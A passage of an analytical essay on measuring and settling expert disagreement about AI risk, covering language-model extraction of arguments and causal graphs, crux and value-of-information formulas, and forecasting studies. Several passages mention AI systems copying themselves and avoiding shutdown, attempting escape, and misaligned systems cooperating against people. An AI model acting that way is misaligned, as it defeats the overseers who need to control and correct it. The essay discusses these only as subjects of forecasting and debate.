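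Evaluative premises make up about a third of clashes in the debate about relationships, compared with an expected quarter. The two sides have only 65 conclusions between them, so this difference could be due to chance. The excess of causal roots is larger, and the researchers' interval for it barely excludes zero.

### How reliable the roots are

Two people independently reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models can restate a summary as premises and a conclusion. But the reviewers worked from summaries that other models had written, not from the transcripts, and they didn't check which premises conflicted or which of those conflicts were root disagreements.

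The evidence for those later stages is mostly that the models agreed with each other. For existential risk, all three models agreed in 86.4% of pairs on whether the two conclusions conflicted. The two models that worked independently both found 74.2% of the clashes in the final list, and they agreed on the type of 84.6% of those. In 72.5% of cases, both matched the final decision about whether a clash was a root. If these rates were independent, both models would find a clash, agree on its type and correctly classify it as root or derivative less than half the time, even taking the final answer as correct.

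Models can also agree because they share a bias. Truong and colleagues mention earlier research by Koçak in which language models diagnosed the sources of conflicts from short descriptions almost as well as people did, but attributed too many to causal beliefs. If the newer models have the same tendency, it would inflate the share of causal roots in all three debates. It would have less effect on differences between the debates, such as the much larger role of forecasts in the debate about jobs.

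The models inferred 42.5% of the evaluative premises, and about three-quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one inferred premise. Truong and colleagues infer these premises by assuming that each speaker is trying to be coherent. Without them, the analysis would miss values that speakers took for granted. But a model may fill a gap with the argument that people on the speaker's side usually make, which the speaker might reject. Two speakers could then appear to disagree about something neither said or believes.

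The speakers also weren't responding to each other. In a conversation, LeCun could have granted that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and explained why this didn't worry him. Yampolskiy could have said whether gradual progress would make any difference. The simulation test depends on how each would react if they settled one point, but we have those reactions only from the models, not from the speakers. We can calculate the answer in the four-node example because we have every probability table, but we have no such tables for the premises from the podcast.

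Sorting premises into only five types also makes some disagreements hard to classify. Altman's premise that AI will make society much richer is a forecast, but the study classifies its clash with Dalio's claim about wealth gaps as causal. When a forecast conflicts with a causal claim, either label is defensible, so the combined figure of two-thirds for existential risk is more reliable than the split between the two types.

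Other disagreements don't fit any of the types well. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed arguments about existential risk as unfalsifiable speculation, while Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI system might escape and improve itself. The models classified one of their two root disagreements as factual, although it is largely about what counts as a scientific argument. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good grounds for a belief, and a causal graph of AI risk has no node for the second kind.

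### From a written argument to a Bayesian network

Meyer's AMTAIR system extracts Bayesian networks from written arguments, and an analyst could use these networks to calculate which disagreements are roots. If two experts' networks had matching nodes and arrows, the analyst could replace one expert's probability tables with the other's, one at a time, and see which other differences disappear.

The system first has a language model write the argument as an outline in a notation called ArgDown, with each effect followed by its causes. In a standard teaching example, rain and a sprinkler both make grass wet, and rain also affects whether the sprinkler is on, so rain appears in the outline under both the grass and the sprinkler. The software then writes a question for each probability the network needs, such as how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains and the sprinkler is off. Adding the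 answers to the outline produces a second format, BayesDown, which the software uses to build the network.

Separating the stages lets a person check the arrows before anyone adds numbers. But the number of probabilities needed grows quickly with the number of causes. A true-or-false node with three true-or-false causes needs eight, and few authors state that many. If a language model guesses the missing ones, the network no longer represents only what the author believes, and someone comparing two such networks could find a root disagreement between two of the model's guesses.

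Meyer tested the system on the sprinkler example and on Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. The validation included comparisons with MTAIR's version and with arguments people had extracted by hand. In the thesis, Meyer calls ground truth a "chimera" in this setting and accepts that extractions may legitimately vary. That seems right, but it means two networks from the same text can differ even if neither contains a mistake.

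An actual mistake appears in the thesis's own account of Carlsmith. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six probabilities, which it credits to the MTAIR model, and gives their product as about 5%. They multiply to 6.4%. Here they are beside Carlsmith's original figures:

| Premise | Listed in the thesis | Carlsmith's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% |
| 2 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
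| 4 | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| Product | 6.4% | 5.1% |

The thesis lists Carlsmith's numbers in a different order, with 50% in place of one of the 40%s, and words the premises differently. Its first premise is that transformative AI will arrive this century, while Carlsmith's is about APS systems and has a deadline of 2070. Someone who compared the two lists line by line would see a disagreement about four of the six premises, even though both lists are supposed to give Carlsmith's own estimates.

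The list is in a background chapter, so it isn't evidence that the software makes such errors, but an automatic extraction could go wrong in the same way. Multiplying the numbers reveals the 50% but not the changed order, because order doesn't affect the product. An analyst has to check each figure against the sentence it came from.

### How much of a graph language models recover

*NoisyCausal* (2026) measured how accurately language models extract causal graphs from text. GPT-4 achieved an F1 score above 85 out of 100 on clean benchmark examples with known graphs. F1 combines the share of extracted arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that the model finds. Smaller models did much worse when the researchers added noise, and the wording of the instructions affected the results.

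Extracting causal diagrams from real documents is much harder. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) removed the causal diagrams from 292 academic papers and asked ten models to reconstruct them from the text. The diagrams, drawn by the papers' authors, had 25 nodes and 37 arrows on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.535 out of 1 for nodes and arrows together. When important items were given more weight, it recovered 57% of the nodes but only 31% of the arrows.

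Between 85% and 90% of the arrows the models drew had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched the authors' diagrams. The models rarely reversed an arrow. Giving the best models the names of all the nodes helped them only slightly, so their main difficulty was choosing which arrows to draw. Saklad and colleagues had to tell the models how many nodes to include, because a text can support graphs at many levels of detail.

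Newer models may do better, but the text limits what any model can recover. About 12% of the nodes in the diagrams don't appear in the papers, and scores were around half as high for the papers that mentioned the fewest nodes as for those that mentioned the most. A podcast guest who never drew a diagram probably leaves out even more of their causal model.

Missed arrows can make experts appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two experts hold identical graphs with 37 arrows, and a model recovers a random 30% of each from their writing. It would find about 11 arrows for each expert, with only three or four in common. The structural Hamming distance between the extracted graphs would be about 16, although the experts' actual graphs are identical. In practice, a model would probably miss many of the same arrows both times, which would reduce the false differences but could also hide real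 ones.

In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) use language models to infer the steps a text leaves out between a cause and an effect. They check the inferred links against a database of 1,560 scientifically validated causal pairs. This check is sensible for learning what causes what, but when comparing experts, even a true link can be wrong to include in an expert's model, because the expert may not believe it.

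An interviewer could still use an extracted graph as a first draft. Its arrows are worth showing to the expert, since the text usually gives some support for them, but a missing arrow is almost no evidence that the expert rejects the link. Once both experts have corrected their graphs, the interviewer can run the simulation test by asking them, for example, "If you agreed about how likely a race is, would you still disagree about oversight?"

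## Cruxes and how much of a disagreement they would settle

To settle a root disagreement once they have found it, two experts need an answerable question, preferably one that can be answered long before the outcome they are arguing about. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the outcome. "Will labs race?" is a crux for the expert with the four-node model, because that expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if they do and 3% if they don't. But an answer can change both experts' views without reducing their disagreement.

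### What counts as a crux

Three numbers describe how a possible crux C bears on one person's view of the outcome U: the chance that the answer is yes, the chance of the outcome after a yes, and the chance of the outcome after a no. They have to fit the person's present probability for the outcome:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Someone who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a forecaster who noticed this. The forecaster thought there was about a 50% chance of changing their mind within seven years, almost certainly towards more worry, and so immediately raised their forecast tenfold.

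The equation also limits how likely a person can consider a large increase in their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to an answer that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a higher chance would by itself put the risk above 0.1%.

A red flag is an event that would greatly alarm a person if it happened, however unlikely they think it is. The typical sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and would have raised it to 1.3% if AI had caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. But the sceptic saw only a 1 in 400 chance of that, and so expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to find out. People often call red flags "cruxes" too, but Rosenberg and colleagues use "crux" only for questions that still matter after allowing for how likely each answer is.

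With two people, we can also call a question a convergent crux if its answer should, on average, bring their views closer together, or a divergent crux if it should move them further apart.

### How much an answer would tell one person

Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their probability for the outcome. We could measure the change in percentage points, but a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use relative entropy, which also served to compare Bostrom's and Goertzel's numbers. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is:

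D(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C) ‖ P(U))

In one example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The relative entropy between each new estimate and her original 20%, using base-10 logarithms, is 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second. The average, weighted by the probability she gives each outcome, is 0.0045.

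That number is hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the most Alice could gain from any question, which is what she would gain from learning the outcome itself. Her maximum is 0.217, so this question gives her about 2% of what she could gain. The maximum is 0.244 for someone who starts at a probability of 25%, and only 0.0034 for someone who starts at 0.1% and is already nearly sure of the outcome.

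### Two people learn something and stay apart

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic who puts it at 1%. Each has a question with a 20% chance of a yes. Suppose both have the same question, perhaps whether evaluators will catch an AI system trying to escape. A yes would reassure the concerned person that evaluations work and alarm the sceptic, who had not expected any system to try.

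| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| After a yes (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.8 |
| After a no (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.3 |
| Average after the answer | 25% | 1% | 24 |

The question is worth about 5% as much as an oracle to the concerned person and 9.5% as much to the sceptic, which is more than most real questions are worth. But the expected gap between the two is still 24 points.

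This is no accident of the numbers. Let p be the probability of a yes, on which both people agree. Let a₁ and a₀ be the more worried person's probabilities for the outcome after a yes and a no, and b₁ and b₀ the other person's. If the same person is more worried after either answer, the expected gap is:

p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀) = [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀] − [p × b₁ + (1 − p) × b₀]

The brackets on the right contain the two people's present probabilities, so the expected gap equals the present gap. If one answer would reverse who is more worried, the expected gap is larger than the present one, because a gap counts as positive in either direction. Two people who agree on how likely a crux is to be true can therefore never expect its answer to narrow the gap between them in percentage points.

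The two experts may still want the answer. In the table, it has a one in five chance of nearly ending their disagreement and a four in five chance of making it somewhat worse.

### When an answer brings people together

Rosenberg and colleagues give another example in which one question would settle almost all of the disagreement. Alice now puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused "transformative" economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree about the risk because Alice sees a 1% chance of such growth and Bob sees a 44% chance. Whether or not the growth happens, the gap will shrink from 39 points to less than one.

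To calculate an expected gap for people like these, an analyst has to decide whose probability of a yes to use. Rosenberg and colleagues take a compromise, the geometric mean of the two people's odds. If w is the resulting probability, their value of discrimination is:

VOD = J(a, b) − [w × J(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × J(a₀, b₀)]

Here a and b are the two people's current probabilities, and J(a, b) is D(a‖b) + D(b‖a), the sum of the relative entropies in both directions. The crux is convergent if the result is positive and divergent if it is negative.

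By this measure, the question in the table above is divergent. The disagreement is 0.364 now and would average 0.473 after the answer, falling to 0.008 after a yes and rising to 0.589 after a no. The increase occurs because J depends on ratios as well as differences, and a no would raise the concerned person's probability from 25 times the sceptic's to 72 times. The earlier result also holds for J. Because J is convex, the average disagreement after the answer can't be lower than the current disagreement when both people give the crux the same probability, so such a crux never has a positive value of discrimination.

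In percentage points, a short formula shows what makes a question convergent. Let A be the more worried person after either answer, and let pA and pB be the two people's probabilities of a yes. Then:

expected reduction in the gap = (pA − w) × (a₁ − a₀) + (w − pB) × (b₁ − b₀)

If expert A is more worried than expert B, and a yes answer to the crux would raise both experts' risk estimates, settling the crux narrows the gap between those estimates when A thought yes was more likely than B did. It widens the gap when A thought yes was less likely. The size of the change depends on how much they disagreed about the likely answer and how much the answer affects their estimates.

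Unlike a double crux, which has to be a crux for both people, a convergent crux can be informative to only one of them. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues' appendix, one person is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence is coming and puts the risk at 60% with or without it. The other sees a 1% chance of it and would raise their risk estimate from 1% to 60% if it came. Finding out whether it is coming wouldn't change the first person's estimate, but the expected gap between the two people falls from 59 points to about 30.

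### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute used these measures in April and May 2023, when Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

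The outcome was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks for calls in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

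| | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 0.10% |
| End | 20% | 0.12% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and the news may have narrowed the gap as much as the arguments did.

Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of surveyed scholars said an adversarial collaboration had changed beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

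Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement.

| Possible explanation | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| The groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments | Moderate evidence against it |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | It accounts for little of the gap |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for it |
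| They had different worldviews, beyond AI | Many signs of it, but no detailed analysis |

The main evidence about how well the two groups understood each other comes from a survey at the end, in which both listed the best arguments on each side. The lists matched well, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one exception. The concerned group's list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, which the sceptics left out of their account of the concerned position.

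Soares had made the same objection to Carlsmith's six premises, and a concerned participant raised it again during the project. The omission suggests that some sceptics had followed the individual arguments without understanding how the concerned group combined them.

### The best shared question

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

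The strongest convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, some version of this question would close more of the gap than any other question with a 2030 deadline.

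Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for the median pair, a concerned participant they call Yael and a sceptic they call Blake.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Risk after a yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk after a no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22.2%. Disagreement falls from 0.493 to 0.466 on the logarithmic measure, a reduction of 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and report that it would shrink by 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of 1.0 point, so "about 5%" is fair by either method.

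Almost all of the reduction comes from Yael, who would worry less after a no. Blake's view hardly depends on the answer. The expected reduction also depends on whose probability of a yes we use. The gap should fall from 22.7 points to 20.9 if we use Blake's 15%, but stay the same if we use Yael's 31.5%. So Blake can expect Yael to move partway toward Blake's view, while Yael has no reason to expect the gap to narrow.

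Participants interpreted a yes answer differently. Some concerned participants thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others thought it would be reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could detect such abilities before a disaster. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only just meet the criteria, and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

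These answers also describe how forecasters' estimates of the risk would change if they learned that an event had happened, not how causing the event would change the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues note that their wording allowed either reading, but think most participants considered everything they could infer from a yes. A forecaster might expect strict AI regulation to reduce the risk and still become more worried on learning that it had passed, because governments would probably pass it only after something alarming happened. An analyst therefore needs to ask a further question about interventions before turning these forecasts into arrows on a causal graph.

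### What would change each side's mind

Different questions mattered to the two groups. The figures below are median values of information, as a percentage of what an oracle would tell each person.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
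| Experts accept an in-principle solution to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities (one-hour version) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Leading superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction will very probably exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people it already trusts would change their minds. This is reasonable, since such people would presumably have seen good evidence. But the question doesn't identify that evidence, so an interviewer would still have to ask what might persuade the superforecasters or the alignment researchers.

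Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups' top cruxes don't otherwise overlap. But they rank the questions by absolute value of information, which puts the question about dangerous capabilities eighth for sceptics, while ranking by percentage of the maximum puts it second. The groups may have had more in common than the absolute ranking suggests, though it is hard to be sure with 11 people in each. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, they found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

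The question about alignment researchers was the strongest divergent crux. In the median pair, Riley put the risk at 30% and saw a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was close to zero, gave the event a 1% chance and would not change that estimate if it happened. The compromise probability of the event is about 5%, which means the expected gap between Riley's and Claire's risk estimates grows from 30 points to about 33.

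Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this result to the groups' distrust of each other's experts, which explains why Claire would ignore the researchers but not why the expected gap widens. If Claire had also given the event a 20% chance and still ignored it, the expected gap would have stayed at 30 points. The gap grows because Claire thinks the good news Riley is hoping for will probably never come.

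### Harms over a thousand years

The groups looked much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of at least half the world's population, and typical human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%.

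| When the first such harm occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected that AI would replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

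The similar totals are partly a verbal agreement, as when two experts both say 10% but count different events. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction before 2100 add up to 15.5%, and the sceptics' add up to 0.06%. Their medians for harms short of extinction over the same period add up to 8% and 7.5%. Adding medians is rough, but the sums suggest that the groups agreed about this century's lesser disasters and that their disagreement was almost entirely about extinction. The totals for later centuries don't separate extinction from the other harms, so we can't tell whether the sceptics expected the same catastrophe as the concerned group but at a later date.

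The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, while the sceptics' was 1%. This suggests that the two groups were also not disagreeing mainly about whether a small number of people would survive.

### Finding better questions

If the adversarial collaboration missed the best cruxes, more careful interviews might find them. McCaslin and colleagues, also at the Forecasting Research Institute, tried this in the conditional trees study. They asked each of 24 interviewees for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that would change that probability considerably. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, given the events already on that branch of the tree. This rule excludes most red flags. The interviewers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise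 criteria.

Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then gave the probabilities needed to calculate each question's value of information. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For deadlines between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

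| Question | Average share of an oracle's value |
|---|---|
| By 2050, AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems deprive many people in some country of money, votes, movement or other rights | 3.55% |
| Best of the popular questions (whether work on aligning superintelligence succeeds) | 0.28% |

The comparison sets a low bar, because people who write popular forecasting questions are usually not trying to predict extinction. With only eight forecasters, one or two could also have a large effect on an average. They made their forecasts quickly, about unlikely events many decades away.

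The study also measured how informative the questions would be to relatively sceptical forecasters, which is different from how much they would bring sceptics and concerned experts together. As the example with 25% and 1% showed, a question can be very informative to both sides without narrowing the gap between them. McCaslin and colleagues found signs that the two sides value different questions. Both found concrete harms from AI informative, but experts put more weight than superforecasters on whether AI systems had been successfully aligned. All the experts in the sample were highly concerned and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference could come from their views of the risk or from their training.

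Writing 75 questions from more than 20 interviews also took a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future projects write only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps use language models to help.

### Why the answers would settle so little

The best shared crux would settle only about 5% of the disagreement. Either the disagreement is mainly about beliefs that can't be tested before 2030, or the study used the wrong questions and the wrong way of asking them.

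The groups did expect different things by 2030. But on the questions where they differed most, the answers hardly mattered to the concerned group:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Concerned group's risk after a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| Four published demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI | 65% | 14% | 21% | 21% |
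| At least four of twelve proposed US policies on AI are in force | 65% | 15% | 20% | 22.9% |
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities (one-hour version) | 25% | 1% | 25% | 22.8% |

If experts accepted a solution to the alignment problem, the concerned group's median risk estimate would fall to 2%, which would end most of the disagreement. But both groups put the chance of that at 5%, so learning the answer can't be expected to bring them closer. A question can close much of the gap only if the groups disagree about its answer and the answer matters to the outcome, and none of these questions met both conditions.

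This supports the view that the disagreement is mostly about the longer run. Seventy years remain between 2030 and 2100, and a concerned person who sees no dangerous capabilities by 2030 can still expect them in 2035. A longer deadline made one question more informative. Whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year up to 2070 was worth 8.9% of an oracle to the median concerned participant. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous.

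The case for a difference in worldview is weaker. Rosenberg and colleagues observed that the concerned group trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics preferred historical base rates and expected the world to change slowly. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised two good objections. First, we don't know whether the concerned participants reason this way about other subjects or only about AI. Second, anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so the concerned group may rely on long arguments because of the position they are defending, not because they generally think that way. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest testing the same people on an unrelated subject, which would help.

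There is also good evidence that the format hid part of the disagreement. Answers to the question about escalating disasters were unstable. The concerned group's median risk estimate, if the answer was yes, was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, so the same event went from raising their estimate to lowering it. For the median sceptic, the question about dangerous capabilities was worth 0.05% as much as an oracle in its short version and 0.90% as much in its long one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data also show that participants' baseline risk estimates changed from one question to the next.

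Participants may have imagined different events when they read the same question. If it asks whether an AI system will resist being shut down, a concerned person may picture a system fighting off a government, while a sceptic may picture a program that meets the criteria on a technicality. They would then give different estimates of the risk if the answer turned out to be yes, even if they would react identically to any particular event. This difference would come from how they pictured the event, and more precise criteria could remove some of it.

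The method's largest gap is probably that it treated the cruxes one at a time. The median sceptic reported a tenfold rise for the question about dangerous capabilities. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, and each of three warning signs would multiply the odds by ten. One sign would take the sceptic to 1%, two to 9% and three to 50%. Real warning signs would overlap, so three would probably raise the estimate by less than this, but nobody asked the participants how they would react to a combination.

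Rosenberg and colleagues also argue that people who disagree strongly probably have no single question that would settle much, because if they did, they would already disagree less. Their example of Alice and Bob is an exception, since economic growth accounts for nearly all of a 39-point gap. Such a question can exist whenever two people largely agree about what follows from an event but disagree about whether it will happen. It would be surprising if the concerned and sceptical groups had one with a 2030 deadline and nobody noticed it among 250 ideas. A somewhat better question seems quite possible, though, because the best 2030 question in the conditional trees study was worth 3.55% as much as an oracle to sceptical forecasters.

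All but one of the questions have a 2030 deadline. Once the answers are known, asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether they react as they predicted. They might not, since concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously.

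## Double crux in practice

Two people can also look for cruxes by talking, without making any forecasts. In 2016 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills at workshops, published a method for finding a double crux, a question that is a crux for both people, so that its answer would move at least one toward the other. CFAR's example is a dispute about school uniforms. One person favours them because they make it harder to tell rich pupils from poor ones, and the other thinks they don't have that effect. Whether they do is a double crux if each person would change sides on learning they were wrong about it.

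### Conditions and steps

CFAR lists four conditions. Both people must accept that they could be wrong, argue in good faith, believe that the question has a true answer, and want to know what it is. The conversation then has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement.
2. Make it precise by defining terms and talking about things somebody could observe. Some disagreements disappear here.
3. Each person lists their own cruxes, and the two compare lists, looking for one they disagree about.
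4. Each person imagines learning that they were wrong about it, and checks whether they would really change their mind about the original question.
5. Repeat the process with the crux as the new disagreement, until they reach something they can look up or test.

In double crux, people say which of their own reasons matter, so nobody spends time refuting a point that wouldn't change anyone's mind. Debaters instead attack the reasons they guess matter to their opponent, and hide the weak points in their own case. CFAR counts finding the crux as a success even before anyone settles it, because the two people then agree on which conclusions follow from which premises.

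In graph terms, the pair is looking for a node that they disagree about and on which the outcome depends in both models. In this invented example, the node is whether AI systems trained mostly in simulations can cope with the real world:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that they can | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they can | 30% | 20% |
| Risk if they can't | 5% | 1% |
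| Risk now | 25% | 2.9% |

The gap is about 22 percentage points now. It would shrink to 10 if such systems can cope and to 4 if they can't. The node can be a symptom rather than a cause of catastrophe, since a symptom can be just as informative about the risk, though not about which policy would help.

### A conversation about AI risk

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan did something close to double crux without following CFAR's steps. Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, worries that very powerful AI could arrive with little warning. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop.

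Cotra began by restating Narayanan's view, and Narayanan corrected one detail. He doesn't think programmers will always have to write code for unusual cases. AI systems can learn to handle them, but often only by doing real tasks in real organisations, which takes time.

Cotra then asked whether skills learned from games, code and simulations would transfer to messier tasks. Narayanan said that significant transfer would count against his view, so this is a crux for him. It seems to be one for Cotra too. She later said she would prefer AI to need billions of data points for each job, because harms would then appear first in smaller forms that people could learn from. This is the closest the conversation came to a double crux. They couldn't settle it, because testing transfer properly requires knowing what a model was trained on, which companies don't publish. To avoid this problem, Narayanan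 suggested testing whether a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, could be developed almost entirely in a laboratory.

Cotra and Narayanan didn't find a shared crux when they discussed whether AI systems can escape and copy themselves. Cotra considered this ability an important warning sign. Narayanan replied that people should assume every model will have it and build defences accordingly, so proof that one did would hardly change his view. The Forecasting Research Institute's best shared question was about almost exactly this ability, which suggests that whether a question is a good crux depends a lot on who is arguing.

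Cotra next identified two assumptions behind Narayanan's optimism: that defenders will keep up with attackers if they build up their defences gradually, and that there will be a clear warning if they fall behind. Narayanan agreed that he held both, and said he would be convinced that some level of capability was too dangerous to build if attackers gained an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity as AI improved. Whether that would happen is a crux for Narayanan, but only partly for Cotra, who also worries that misaligned AI systems might cooperate with each other against people. Defenders who rely on AI could then lose even if the technology favoured defence.

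Cotra also described a trial in which AI guided high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather control the materials, but he could support some kind of pause if the evidence was strong and openly available models weren't as capable as the best ones. They might therefore support similar policies after such a warning. They disagreed about whether a warning would come in time, which Cotra called the biggest difference between their worldviews.

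When she asked why he expected one, Narayanan gave three reasons. Progress is probably gradual by default, good measurement can make it more gradual, and without gradual progress there is nothing observable to base policy on. The third is a reason to hope for gradual progress, not evidence that it will happen, so it doesn't belong among the causes in a diagram of his causal model.

Finally, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside AI companies and finding that AI systems were leading teams and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views, and Cotra said such information would help show whether the world was the one she feared. Both supported rules requiring companies to disclose more. Narayanan also said that a general personal assistant that worked well by 2025 or 2026 would be a big shift.

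Cotra asked most of the questions, so the conversation shows much more about what would change Narayanan's mind than about what would change hers. Neither gave probabilities. It has also been hard to tell whose view later events support. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents were automating hours-long programming tasks in 2025 and that an Anthropic model showed nation-state-level hacking ability by March 2026. But training data for programming is easy to collect, so success there is weak evidence of transfer. And a more capable attacker doesn't show that the balance has shifted toward attackers, because defenders can use the same models.

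### Why there may be no double crux

Critics of the method argue that careful people rarely have a single crux on a controversial question. Suppose an expert starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe, then considers ten independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the estimate to about 86%. If one piece turned out to be worthless, the estimate would only fall to 81%. It would fall below 50% only if at least five were worthless. No single piece of evidence would change this expert's mind, and two such experts are even less likely to share a crux.

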